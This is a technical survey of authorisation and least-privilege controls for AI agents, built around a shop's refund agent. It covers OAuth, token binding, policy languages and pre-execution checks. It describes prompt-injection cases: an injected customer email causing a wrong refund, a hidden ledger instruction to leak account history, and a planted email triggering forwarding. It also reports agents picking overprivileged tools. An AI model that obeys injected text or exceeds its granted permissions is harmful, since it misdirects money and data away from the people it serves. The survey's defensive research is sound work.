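An agent can also end up with more scopes than its task needs. If the server's first reply doesn't name the scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope the server advertises. Under the specification, that list should be the minimum for basic use, but if a developer lists every scope the server supports, clients will request them all. When a client asks for more scope after a 403, it combines the new scopes with those it requested before. This preserves permissions the agent still needs, but an agent that issued one refund in the morning may still be able to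 issue refunds while answering delivery questions in the afternoon. The owner could prevent this by using separate connections for the two kinds of work.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that the release introduces no fundamentally new authorisation concepts but clarifies how established ones apply to agents. This seems right. It is good news for companies that already run OAuth, but it also explains why the release still doesn't address the hard part of the refund decision.

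### Passing authority to another agent

When the support agent hands a manager's $350 refund to the payment agent, it could forward the manager's token. The payment service would then receive a request that identifies only the manager.

OAuth's token exchange standard, RFC 8693, can preserve the difference. An agent sends the authorisation server a token for the person whose authority it wants to use, together with a token for itself, and receives a new token that names both. After a further exchange for the payment agent, the token could contain:

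```
{ "sub": "manager",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "support-agent" } } }
```

The top-level `sub` field names the manager, whose authority the token carries. The outer `act` field names the agent now acting, and the inner one names the agent before it. RFC 8693 requires recipients to base access decisions only on the top-level fields and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The chain is therefore useful to an investigator, but enforcing a rule such as "refuse any refund that passed through an outside agent" would need something beyond the standard. The standard also lets the authorisation server decide whether the new token allows less than the old one.

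Exchanges with a single agent are fairly well understood. WorkOS, which sells identity software, notes that NIST treats chains of agents as an open question. In such a chain, one agent starts another, which calls a third. Organizations that can avoid these chains should probably do so for now.

#### Binding a token to a key

A token that passes through several agents has more chances to leak. RFC 9449, known as DPoP, makes a stolen token useless without the client's private key. The client creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token. With each request, the client sends a short statement, signed with the private key, that contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving server checks the signature against the fingerprint.

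The DPoP signature doesn't cover the body of the request, where an MCP call carries its arguments. If an agent requests a refund, DPoP shows that the right client sent the request to the right address, but it relies on the connection's ordinary encryption to prevent the amount from being changed in transit. DPoP also doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over the client and can use its private key.

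#### Tokens that can only become narrower

With token exchange, an agent has to go back to the authorisation server whenever it wants a more limited token. Macaroons, a token format that Google researchers and others introduced in 2014, allow the holder to add restrictions alone. The payment service starts with a secret key *K* and computes a signature over the token's identifier:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

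HMAC is a function that combines a key with a message to give a short value, from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. The support agent receives *s*₀. Before passing the token on, it adds the condition "order = 4417" and uses the old signature as the key for a new one:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "order = 4417")

It hands over the conditions and *s*₁ but keeps *s*₀. The payment agent can add another condition in the same way, such as an expiry at five o'clock. It can't remove the order number, because it would need *s*₀ to do that. The payment service has *K*, so it can repeat the calculation and check the signature and the conditions.

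This is close to the refund ticket that a capability system would give the agent, except that the agent can narrow the ticket's scope itself. The payment service must be able to interpret every condition, and must refuse any token with a condition it doesn't recognise. The method also depends on the support agent choosing the right condition, because a model misled by an email can produce a valid token for the wrong order.

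NIST mentions another OAuth effort, Transaction Tokens, that would pass the context of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that authority narrows as they delegate it.

### Keeping secrets away from the model

The model doesn't need to see any of these credentials. If a payment key appears in its conversation, an attacker can try to extract it with an injected instruction, and the harness may copy it into a log. A custodian, an ordinary program that holds the key, keeps it out of the conversation. It receives the agent's request for an operation and either adds the key to the outgoing call or makes the call itself.

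In the shop, the harness could send a custodian a request to refund order 4417. The custodian would attach the payment key, forward the request only to the payment company's address, and return the result without the key. An MCP server that holds its own token for the bank does the same for the agent that calls it.

A custodian is also a convenient place to check refunds, since every refund request already passes through it. Without this check, an attacker who persuades the agent to request a bad refund can take money without stealing the key, because the custodian will use the key on the agent's behalf.

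Users can also put secrets into the conversation. MCP's elicitation feature lets a person supply missing information during a task. NIST warns that agents could use it to request passwords and then impersonate the user, and notes the protocol's warning against collecting sensitive information this way. A support desk should tell its staff that the agent never needs their password.

### New protocols or better assembly

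Several groups are trying to standardise more of this procedure, and two of their proposals have the same name.

Hardt's new protocol, AAuth, is a response to a problem with OAuth, in which each authorisation server issues its own client IDs, so an ID from Google is not valid at GitHub. AAuth gives every agent an identifier of the form `aauth:local@domain` and a signing key that anyone can look up at a published address. The agent uses the key to sign its requests. In the simplest of five access modes, the resource decides on the basis of that identity alone, and the most elaborate mode involves four parties. MCP's web-address IDs address the same problem within OAuth, which weakens the case for a new protocol somewhat, although those IDs identify a client program and AAuth aims to identify the agent. Hardt published version 11 on 25 September 2026 as an individual Internet-Draft at the IETF,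 which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Such a draft is one contributor's proposal and has no formal standing there.

*Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that Hardt's proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard. The other AAuth, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, would extend OAuth rather than work alongside it. Readers who see "AAuth support" in a product description may need to check which one the vendor means.

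The Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) takes the opposite approach to Hardt's. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes best practices built from existing standards and defines no new protocol. It treats an agent as a workload, a running program of the kind that SPIFFE already identifies. The security vendor SecureW2 summarizes the March draft in *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, reporting that each agent carries exactly one identifier and that the draft calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity". The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted the draft, and in September it replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version with a group document. Adoption gives AIMS a firmer position at the IETF than either AAuth has, but it is still a draft, intended as information for implementers.

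In IDPro's *Assembly Required*, one of the people behind AIMS argues that "we don't have a standards gap. We have an assembly gap." This is persuasive for an agent that works inside one company. The company can already give its agent a separate identity, a short-lived token and a limited set of scopes, and if it hasn't, a new protocol would not have helped. Hardt's case for a new protocol is stronger when an unfamiliar agent arrives from another organisation, because the two sides may have no shared authorisation server and no earlier relationship.

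NIST is working mainly on the first situation. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards apply to agents. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the project does not aim to manage access for external agents from untrusted sources, though later stages may. On 27 October, NIST published its design tenets in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and three colleagues, 2026). The tenets are advice on designing identity systems, so a product can't conform to them the way it can conform to a protocol.

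As of early December 2026, no agent-specific standard is finished. The practical choice for the shop's support agent is OAuth with a pre-registered client and short-lived tokens, plus key binding if the payment company supports it. This work would still be useful under any of these proposals, since AIMS builds on OAuth and the shop would need a record of the agent, a person responsible for it and a decision about its authority in every case.

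### What identity cannot show

Even if the owner has done all of this well, a customer's email can still cause the model to refund the wrong order. Suppose the agent has its own identifier, the manager's name is in the record, and the token works only at the payment server, expires in an hour and is useless to a thief without the private key. The refund request still passes every identity check, because it comes from the right agent with a valid token and a correct signature.

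Better identification would not have caught this. The file at an MCP client's web address must contain an ID, a name and the addresses to which authorisation codes are returned. It need not mention the model or its instructions, so the vendor can replace the model and the agent will look the same to every server it calls. A stricter system could record the exact model and system prompt and prove cryptographically that they were running. The payment company would then know which model had read the email, but not how that model would respond to it. Mistral Large had the same identity throughout Mellafe Zuvic's tests, but how often it attempted the unauthorised call depended largely on the wording of the injected text.

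## Setting the permissions a task needs

Once the payment company can recognise the support agent, somebody at the shop has to write down what the agent may do. A decision point can't apply the owner's three refund limits until somebody writes them as conditions a program can test. The agent also does work other than refunds, which those limits don't cover.

Surapani and colleagues list five levels at which designers should limit an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs a given tool, the arguments of the call, the data that comes back to the model, and the authority it passes to other agents. With those in mind, the owner might write this policy:

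```
SUPPORT AGENT, handling one customer's complaint
Refuse anything not listed here.

ALLOW   read_email     if the sender is this customer
ALLOW   read_order     if the order belongs to this customer
                       (leave out the full card number)
ALLOW   issue_refund   if the order belongs to this customer
                       and refunds on this order, with this one,
                           stay within $200 and the price paid
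                       and today's refunds, with this one,
                           stay within $1,000
                       and the money goes to the card that paid
FORBID  issue_refund   if the bank has reversed the payment
ALLOW   send_reply     if the recipient is this customer

If only the $200 limit blocks a refund, ask a manager.
Another agent may receive permission for this refund only.
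```

The shop's ticket system fills in "this customer" by matching the sender to a customer account before the model reads the email. If the model filled it in, an injected instruction could change which customer is selected.

Instead of the owner writing such rules by hand for every task, someone could write a template for each kind of task, a model could derive rules from the task, or software could learn what a user tends to allow. The choice affects whom the shop must trust and which mistakes it should expect.

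| Source of the policy | Whom the shop must trust | Cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules an operator writes | The operator, and whoever keeps the rules current | Expert time for every kind of task | Cases nobody foresaw; rules that go out of date |
| Reusable task templates | The template's author, and whoever picks the template for a run | Some work per kind of task, little per run | Permissions that only a few runs of that kind need |
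| Rules a model derives from the task | The model, and whoever decides what it may read | A model call and some delay per task | Misread tasks; missing facts |
| Learned user preferences | The user's past choices, and the software that generalises from them | A record of past decisions | Repeated careless approvals; bad guesses in new situations |

### Written rules and their language

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a policy language for agents that comes close to the rules above. Each Progent rule has an effect (allow or forbid), the name of one tool, and conditions on that tool's arguments. The conditions can compare values, look them up in a list or match them against a text pattern. For the kettle, a rule might be:

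`allow issue_refund when { order == 4417 and amount <= 200 }`

When the agent proposes a tool call, Progent checks that tool's forbid rules first and blocks the call if one matches. Otherwise, it allows the call only if an allow rule matches. A rule can also include a fallback, which stops the agent, asks the user, or tells the model why the call failed so that it can try something else.

The language can't express the shop's daily limit. Conditions can refer only to the call's arguments and fixed values, so a rule can't add today's earlier refunds to the new amount. The shop could work around this with an ordinary program that rewrites the rule as the total grows. With $980 already refunded, the condition would become `amount <= 20`.

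Rules based on tool names also have to be repeated for each tool that reaches the same data. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead. An application describes its data as a tree, such as years containing months containing days, and a permission pairs part of the tree with an action. For example, `Year(2026)::Month(June), read` lets an agent read the June 2026 calendar by any route that AC4A controls.

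For API calls, the application's developer supplies a *permission function* that takes the call's name and arguments and returns the permissions that would be sufficient. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted from this set and allows the call only if nothing remains. If an agent with permission for June's events asks for July's, the July permission remains, so AC4A refuses the call.

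Web pages have no call to inspect, so a configuration file uses selectors, patterns that pick out parts of a page, to link those parts to resources and actions. In Outlook's web calendar, for instance, the file links the grid of events to reading the month on display, and the "New event" button to creating events. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers every linked part that the agent lacks permission for. It repeats the check whenever the page or the permissions change.

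Parts of a page that match no selector stay visible, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Websites change often, and if a redesign breaks a selector, the agent may see data that the file used to hide. According to Sharma and Grossman, AC4A's main practical limitation is the need to write and maintain these mappings.

The March 2026 evaluation consists of two demonstrations, a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that used Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. With read access to the June calendar, the agent could find a free date but could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights, but needed separate permissions to book flight DL 1847 and to read the credit card. The same permissions worked for an agent that made API calls and one that used a browser. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works on real sites,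 but they do not include attack success rates or counts of wrongly blocked tasks.

AC4A does not yet support conditions on amounts. To allow purchases under $200, a developer would have to define "checkout under $200" as a separate resource. AC4A's permissions also last until somebody removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a given day could later delete another. The shop could use resource permissions to decide which orders the agent may see, but it would still need argument rules for refunds.

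### Templates and the ceiling on a run

The shop handles hundreds of complaints that differ only in the customer and the order. In the Agent Access Model, the 2026 design from Cloudflare, Silverlock sets permissions in reusable templates. A person defines once what a kind of task may access, and each run fills in details such as the customer and the order. The number of policies then grows with the number of distinct tasks, not the number of runs.

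A template alone could give an agent more authority than the person who started it. At the start of each run, the access engine therefore keeps only what the template and both parties' authority have in common:

*ceiling* = *template* ∩ *authority of the initiating principal* ∩ *authority of the agent service*

A run gets only the permissions shared by the task template, the agent's own account and the person who starts it. Suppose the complaint template and the agent's account both allow refunds up to $200. If a clerk who may refund only $100 starts the run, the limit is $100. The engine then applies any further restrictions from the owners of the data. The agent can ask for less authority during the run, but getting more requires a newly authorised task.

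In Silverlock's worked example, a nightly agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers. Its permission ceiling lasts ten minutes and covers the report, reads of the two ledgers, a vendor-support operation, and one structured message to the finance channel. One ledger contains a hidden instruction to attach the account history to a support case. The ceiling would have allowed this, because some runs legitimately need vendor support, and a template that covers exceptions gives every run the permissions for them. The attack fails only because a separate mechanism, the Trust Ratchet, withdrew the vendor-support permission before the agent received the processor's report, which counts as protected data.

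The design also includes the Grant Review Loop, which proposes corrections to templates. It uses records from the enforcement points rather than the agent's own account of what it did. If many successful runs never use a permission, the loop proposes removing it. If work repeatedly fails in runs where the same permission was refused, the loop can propose adding it, provided the task's definition and the resource's owner support the request. A person decides whether to approve each change, and approved changes apply only to future runs.

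Suppose the agent keeps failing to resolve complaints about missing parcels because its template doesn't let it query the courier. The loop would send the shop's owner a proposal with those failures attached, but the current run still couldn't make the query. This delay is useful because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. An unused permission can also look unnecessary when it exists for a rare recovery procedure. Silverlock gives no thresholds for "many" runs and no test results, so a shop that adopted the loop would have to set its own thresholds and test them.

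Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines a related architecture that limits the permissions each role can have, uses a classifier to estimate which ones the current task needs, and prohibits certain combinations.

### Letting a model write the rules

Permission templates suit repeated tasks, but a general-purpose assistant may receive a request that nobody has made before, and its owner is unlikely to write a policy for it first. A model can write the policy in seconds. However, if the model reads an attacker's text while doing so, the attacker can influence both the policy and the agent.

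*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025), a paper from Google, describes Conseca, a system that restricts what the policy-writing model reads. A developer decides which context to trust. The model receives the user's request, the trusted context and the tools' documentation, but not the contents of emails or files. It writes a set of constraints with a reason for each, and an ordinary program checks the agent's actions against them. The agent itself can still read everything it needs.

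In one Conseca example, a user called Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The trusted context contains her username and the known email addresses. Conseca's policy allows sending email from Alice to work addresses if the subject contains "urgent", and forbids deleting email. Developers can have the user approve a policy like this before the task starts.

Such a policy can easily be wrong. The generated rule checks whether the recipient's address contains `@work.com` but doesn't require the address to end there. As printed, it would also match `eve@work.com.example.net`, which could belong to anyone. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest that a simpler language could avoid the complexity of such patterns.

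In a test of 20 file and email tasks, each run five times with Gemini 1.5 Pro, an agent completed 14.0 tasks on average without any policy and 12.0 with a prototype of Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, and none under one that blocked all changes. A separate security test used a planted email asking the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when its task was only to sort email. Conseca allowed forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The security test used one planted message in a synthetic mailbox, so it illustrates the idea but gives little basis for estimating an attack success rate.

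Restricting the model's context also means its policies can't account for actions that depend on untrusted data. If the user says "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email", the model has to write the policy without the email that lists those tasks. The support agent has this problem all the time, because the complaint is in the customer's email. Conseca could write a policy for "handle this complaint", but without the email, that policy would add little to the shop's template.

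*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar restriction to coding agents. A model predicts the permissions a task will need before any repository text or tool output is available. The host program uses the prediction to limit permissions for the whole task, and any sub-agents receive their authority from within that limit.

#### How Progent treats a widening

Progent can also use a model to write its rules, but it lets the model revise them as the agent works. The model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need to change, without seeing the result. It reads the result and proposes a new policy only if it answers yes.

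By then the model may have read an attacker's text, so a separate program compares the new policy with the old. Write *A*(*P*) for the set of all tool calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P*′ for the proposed one. The change is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one would have blocked. Progent applies narrowings automatically and sends every other change for approval. To tell them apart, it uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one does not.

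Suppose the current rule allows refunds up to $200 on order 4417. After reading the order record, the model proposes lowering the limit to $60. The old rule already allowed every refund that the new one allows, so the change takes effect. If an injected email instead leads the model to replace order 4417 with order 4520, Progent treats the change as an expansion. The new rule still covers only one order, but it would allow a refund on 4520 that the old rule blocks.

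Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading text that contains injected instructions. GPT-4o ran the agent and wrote Progent's policies. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent remained about as useful as before. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining ASB failures involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

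The solver contributed little to these results. To simulate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every expansion automatically, so they mainly measured how well GPT-4o wrote policies. Without any updates, the initial policy had already cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. With human review, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted money transfers and would reject an attacker's address. Real reviewers make mistakes, but only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to examine.

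GPT-4o is also an old model, and fewer attacks succeed against newer ones even without a policy. In the same tests, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that malicious tool results could cause an update to relax those policies. The solver guards against this only if whoever approves expansions rejects the bad ones. It can't check the initial policy this way because there is no earlier policy to compare it with. Progent also assumes that the user's request is honest, which is reasonable for an employee's assistant. A support desk would have to make sure that what Progent treats as the user's request is the shop's own instruction and not the customer's email.

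### Learning what a user would allow

A task description often leaves out what the user would mind. An assistant that books a doctor's appointment may need to share a phone number, and some people would also let it share their medical history. Zhou and Zhang describe several systems designed to account for these preferences. One predicts which data a person would share in a given context. Another, Janus, applies the user's standing rules first and passes the remaining calls to an assistant that can consult the user. A third lets users record reusable decisions to allow, ask or deny, based on an action's consequences.

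These systems can ask users fewer questions, but they learn from approvals that people may have given without much thought. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Software trained on such a record would learn to approve most requests.

Software that acts on a person's preferences must also stay within that person's authority. At the shop, only a manager may approve a $350 refund, even if the software correctly predicts that a clerk wants to approve it. Learned preferences are therefore safest for choosing among actions that are already permitted.

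### Finding the smallest permissions for a plan

Often the agent has already made a plan, and it remains to determine which permissions the plan needs. Services usually grant permissions in bundles, as OAuth scopes carried by a token, and several scopes may authorise the same call. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can each be authorised through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy.

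Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. MiniScope takes each service's published list of scopes and the methods each one opens, and arranges them in a hierarchy. If everything scope *a* opens is also open to scope *b*, then *a* sits below *b*. The agent submits its plan as a set of calls, and a solver chooses scopes to

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

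where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 otherwise. At least one selected scope must cover every call in the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it opens.

Suppose the support agent plans to look up an order and refund it. The payment company offers `orders:read`, which opens 12 methods, `refunds:write`, which opens 3, and `payments:all`, which opens 40. Either the first two together or `payments:all` alone would be enough, so the solver picks the pair, which opens 15 methods instead of 40. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can open more methods than necessary. If two calls each have a narrow scope that opens 5 methods, but a single scope that opens 6 covers both calls, choosing separately opens 10 methods instead of 6.

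MiniScope then prompts the user to approve any scopes the agent doesn't already hold. It also keeps the real credentials and attaches them only to calls within the approved scopes.

In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on model-generated requests for ten applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. They gave five language models the same plans and scope lists and asked them to choose the scopes that granted the least privilege each plan needed. The proprietary models matched MiniScope's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and the open models 20% to 34%. On tasks that spanned several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen3-30B's allowed 2.19 times as many. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time.

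They also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that gave it access to 50 methods, but it needed only 32. The extra permissions allowed it to change and delete email, although the interface advertised only read access. The vendors may have changed these connectors since.

MiniScope can't be finer than the scopes it works with, so it leaves a refund's order number and amount unchecked.

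Xu (2026) found, in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, that some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. For these tasks, two or more sets are sufficient, none can shrink without breaking the task, and each allows something the others don't. The study used tasks generated from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. There was no single smallest set for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's resources.

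For example, an agent can read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permission scopes. One opens 286 methods across 10 services, including methods that change data. The other is read-only but opens 565 methods across 27 services. MiniScope, which ranks scopes by method count, would favour the first, while an owner worried about damage would prefer the second. Its comparison with language models has the same problem, because it counts a model's sufficient choice of scopes as overprivileged whenever that choice opens more methods than MiniScope's. Some of those choices may have been no worse than MiniScope's.

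Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. The tasks came from the tables rather than from people's requests, so it is unknown how often real agents face such choices.

### Choosing the plan before the permissions

Even a perfect solver has to work from the plan it is given. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan, because a wasteful plan can need every permission requested for it.

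Take their earlier example of an assistant preparing a report. Suppose its grant *G* allows it to read the approved records, run programs on the company's machines, and send the finished report to a named recipient. It has two plans:

| Plan | Permissions it requires | Within the grant? |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Read the approved records; run a local program; send the report | Yes |
| Hosted | Read a broader dataset; send it to an outside analysis service; send the report | No |

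If the assistant proposes the hosted plan, MiniScope could identify the permissions that plan needs, and the plan would fail if any of them were removed. A user who saw only the request for those permissions might conclude that the report can't be written without sending the data outside.

Zhou and Zhang would have the system compare plans first. Let Π_q(*g*) be the candidate plans that achieve goal *g* with at least quality *q*, and let *A*(π) be the permissions that plan π requires. The planner looks for

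π ∈ Π_q(*g*) such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*

The quality condition prevents the planner from choosing a plan merely because it requires little access. If both plans produce an accurate and complete report, only the local one satisfies the formula, and the assistant should use it. If several plans satisfied the formula, the planner would compare how much data each one reads and discloses, what it costs to run, and how much effort it requires from the user.

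Suppose instead that the local program can't read scanned records, so its report would leave out a third of all the records. The local plan then falls short of *q*, and no remaining plan fits the grant. The system could ask for a limited extension, such as permission to send only the scanned records to the service. It could also offer the incomplete report, or ask the user what matters most.

The formula doesn't include a way to generate candidate plans or to judge a report's quality before it is written. In practice, a model will probably do much of both. If the model doesn't generate the local plan, the formula can't select it.

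There is some evidence that models don't seek out lower-privilege options on their own. Parkinson and colleagues cite a benchmark of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more privilege than they needed in over 30% of cases. They propose *elastic least privilege*, an approach that shows the planner how much of a budget each choice would use. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily borrow more, within limits its owner has set. Borrowing draws on the budget, which refills over time. Reading might use 1 unit, writing 3 and changing settings 9, with a multiplier that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The planner can choose a route that uses fewer units and hand back permissions it has finished with. A separate component issues the credentials and enforces the budget, so the planner can't exceed it even if it ignores how many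 units each choice uses.

Parkinson and colleagues published this in October 2026 as a research proposal without an evaluation, and it is an open question whether planners would use the prices reliably. Xu's results suggest that showing a model its options helps only partly. Six frontier models chose from pools of minimal and larger grants, and they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But Xu also scored each grant by how many operations it allowed, how many of those could change data, how many services it reached and how much administrative power it gave. In 22.1% of the decisions, the pool contained another grant that was at least as limited as the chosen one on all four measures and more limited on at least one.

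## Checking each action before it runs

Once the shop has a written policy, some component has to check each action against it and block any that it forbids. Where the operator puts this component determines which facts it can use and how easily an agent can bypass it.

### Where a check can sit

When an agent issues a refund, the action passes through several programs. The model proposes a tool call, the harness forwards it to a tool server, the server turns it into a request to the payment company, and the request leaves over the network. Other actions don't use a tool whose name describes what they do. An agent that books a parcel collection on a courier's website clicks in a browser, and an agent that writes code starts programs on a computer.

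| Place | What a check there sees | What it misses | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool's name and arguments, the task, the conversation | What the tool does once it runs; anything the agent does without a tool call | A tool call, before it leaves the harness |
| Tool server or gateway | Calls from every agent that uses it, with their tokens | The user's task, unless the harness passes it on; routes that avoid the server | The same call from any agent, even one with a faulty harness |
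| Browser's web requests | The address, method and contents of each request | Traffic in other formats; the reason for the request | An order or a deletion, whichever clicks led to it |
| Operating system | The files, programs and connections a process uses | What a file or a message means to the business | Access to files and programs outside the permitted set |
| Outgoing network traffic | The destination, and the contents if they are readable | The meaning of encrypted traffic; secrets hidden in permitted traffic | Connections to destinations nobody approved |

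Rules about orders and amounts are easiest to apply in the harness or at the tool server, because the call still contains an order number and an amount. A firewall can't apply them, because $60 and $600 refunds go to the same company over the same kind of encrypted connection. But a check in the harness misses any connection the agent opens itself, so the shop also needs a firewall that lets only the refund tool's server reach the payment company.

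If every agent's calls pass through a gateway, an organisation can apply one set of rules to all of them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends gateways as one of five layers of control, alongside authentication, tracking where data came from, isolation, and policy checks on calls. Research has concentrated more on permissions than on network controls. The review *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) counts six papers on access control and capabilities but one on controlling outgoing traffic.

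### Deciding a refund line by line

ScopeGate, the control that Mellafe Zuvic built after auditing the frameworks, shows that a refund check needs little code. It makes its decision without using a model, and it can run inside the application, as a separate program on the same machine, or at a gateway.

Suppose a customer returns an $80 toaster, order 4431, and the shop's refund tool still accepts a destination. When the ticket opens, an ordinary program copies the order number and the card that paid from the shop's records into the policy. It sets the ceiling to the price or the shop's $200 limit, whichever is lower:

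```
issue_refund
    order     must be 4431
    account   must be card_2209
    amount    must be from 0 to 80
    needs a key that prevents duplicates
```

ScopeGate's procedure, in plain words, is:

```
1  If the policy does not list this tool:            DENY
2  If a restricted argument has a value outside
   its permitted set:                                DENY
3  If the tool moves money, and the amount is not
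   a finite number from 0 to the ceiling:            DENY
4  If the tool needs a duplicate-prevention key
   and the context has none:                         DENY
5  Otherwise:                                        ALLOW
   If anything goes wrong on any line:               DENY
```

Line 1 refuses unknown tools, including slightly misspelt versions of known ones. Line 2 is the check that the audited frameworks lack by default.

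Line 3 limits the amount. Line 4 requires a key to help prevent a double refund when the harness retries a request after a timeout. The payment company can recognise the repeated key and ignore the second request. ScopeGate checks only that a key is present, so this protection works only if the harness uses the same key for the retry and the payment company supports duplicate detection.

The last line matters because a strange input can crash a checking program. If the harness treated a crash as permission, an attacker could get a refund approved by crashing the check.

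Here are three calls the support agent might propose, all for order 4431 and all with a key:

| Arguments | Decided at | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| `amount=80, account=card_2209` | Line 5, after passing the rest | Allow |
| `amount=80, account=acct_7731` | Line 2, because the account is not in the permitted set | Deny |
| `amount=NaN, account=card_2209` | Line 3, because the amount is not a finite number | Deny |

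NaN, short for "not a number", is a special value that computers use for results such as zero divided by zero. Checking whether NaN is greater or less than a number always returns false, so a rule that denies amounts greater than 80 would let NaN through. An early prototype of ScopeGate had this bug, which Mellafe Zuvic's own test cases exposed. The current version checks whether the amount is within the range. This check also returns false for NaN, so ScopeGate refuses the call.

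Mellafe Zuvic then tried 48 fixed cases, including invisible characters, lookalike letters, arguments of the wrong type and missing keys. ScopeGate wrongly allowed none of them. In another test, a model acting as the attacker had 40 rounds and was told the reason for each refusal before it tried again. ScopeGate denied all 29 of its unauthorised attempts. The other rounds produced nine malformed calls and two harmless ones. In a separate control test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls. These are small tests by the system's own designer, and they don't rule out a low failure rate. The code makes them more convincing, because anyone can follow the five lines and see why an unlisted account fails.

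The procedure works only if its permitted values are sound, so Mellafe Zuvic requires that they come from the operator's own data, never from a model's output, and that they stay fixed during the conversation. Otherwise an attacker who controls the model could add an account to the list and then send a refund to it. Keeping the values fixed is inconvenient when a customer mentions a second order halfway through a complaint, because the shop has to open a new session for it. The fixed ceiling also can't enforce the shop's $1,000 daily limit, which depends on earlier refunds.

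### Using a model for facts but not for decisions

Some rules depend on facts that no database contains. For example, the shop might forbid the agent from sending order details to an address it found in an attachment. Applying that rule requires working out where the address came from, which may involve reading the conversation.

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to interpret language but leaves the decision to fixed rules. Before each tool call, ActGov fills in a form about the call. Ordinary code completes the fields it can derive from the tool's name, the arguments and the history, such as whether a required approval is still outstanding. The model completes the fields that require some understanding of language, and can only choose from a fixed list of answers. Further fields combine these answers with "and", "or" and "not".

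Three groups of rules then apply to the completed form. One limits the task to the tools and resources it needs. Another prohibits certain actions in every task, such as sending data out in response to injected text. The third sets conditions for doubtful cases, for instance when the origin of an argument is uncertain.

Before deployment, a solver like the one in Progent searches for any way to fill in the form that the rules would handle unsafely. In simplified notation, with *r* for a completed form and *A*(*r*) for the safety requirement, it looks for

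∃ *r* : rules(*r*) = allow, and not *A*(*r*)

If the solver finds such a form, the designers revise the rules. If it finds none, the rules satisfy the requirement for every possible form. The proof doesn't cover whether the information in the form is true. If an attachment causes the model to record falsely that an address came from the shop's own records, the rules may allow the message even though they are applied correctly. The design still limits what an attacker can achieve by deceiving the model, because a wrong answer can't add a tool or rewrite a rule.

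Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov with four models on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents must follow some third-party instructions and ignore others. On AgentDyn, attacks succeeded in at most 0.7% of runs with ActGov, compared with 3.6% to 11.1% without a defence. No attacks succeeded against ActGov on AgentDojo. But agents usually completed fewer tasks with ActGov. When there was no attack, DeepSeek-v4-pro finished 76.7% of the AgentDyn tasks without ActGov and 60.0% with it.

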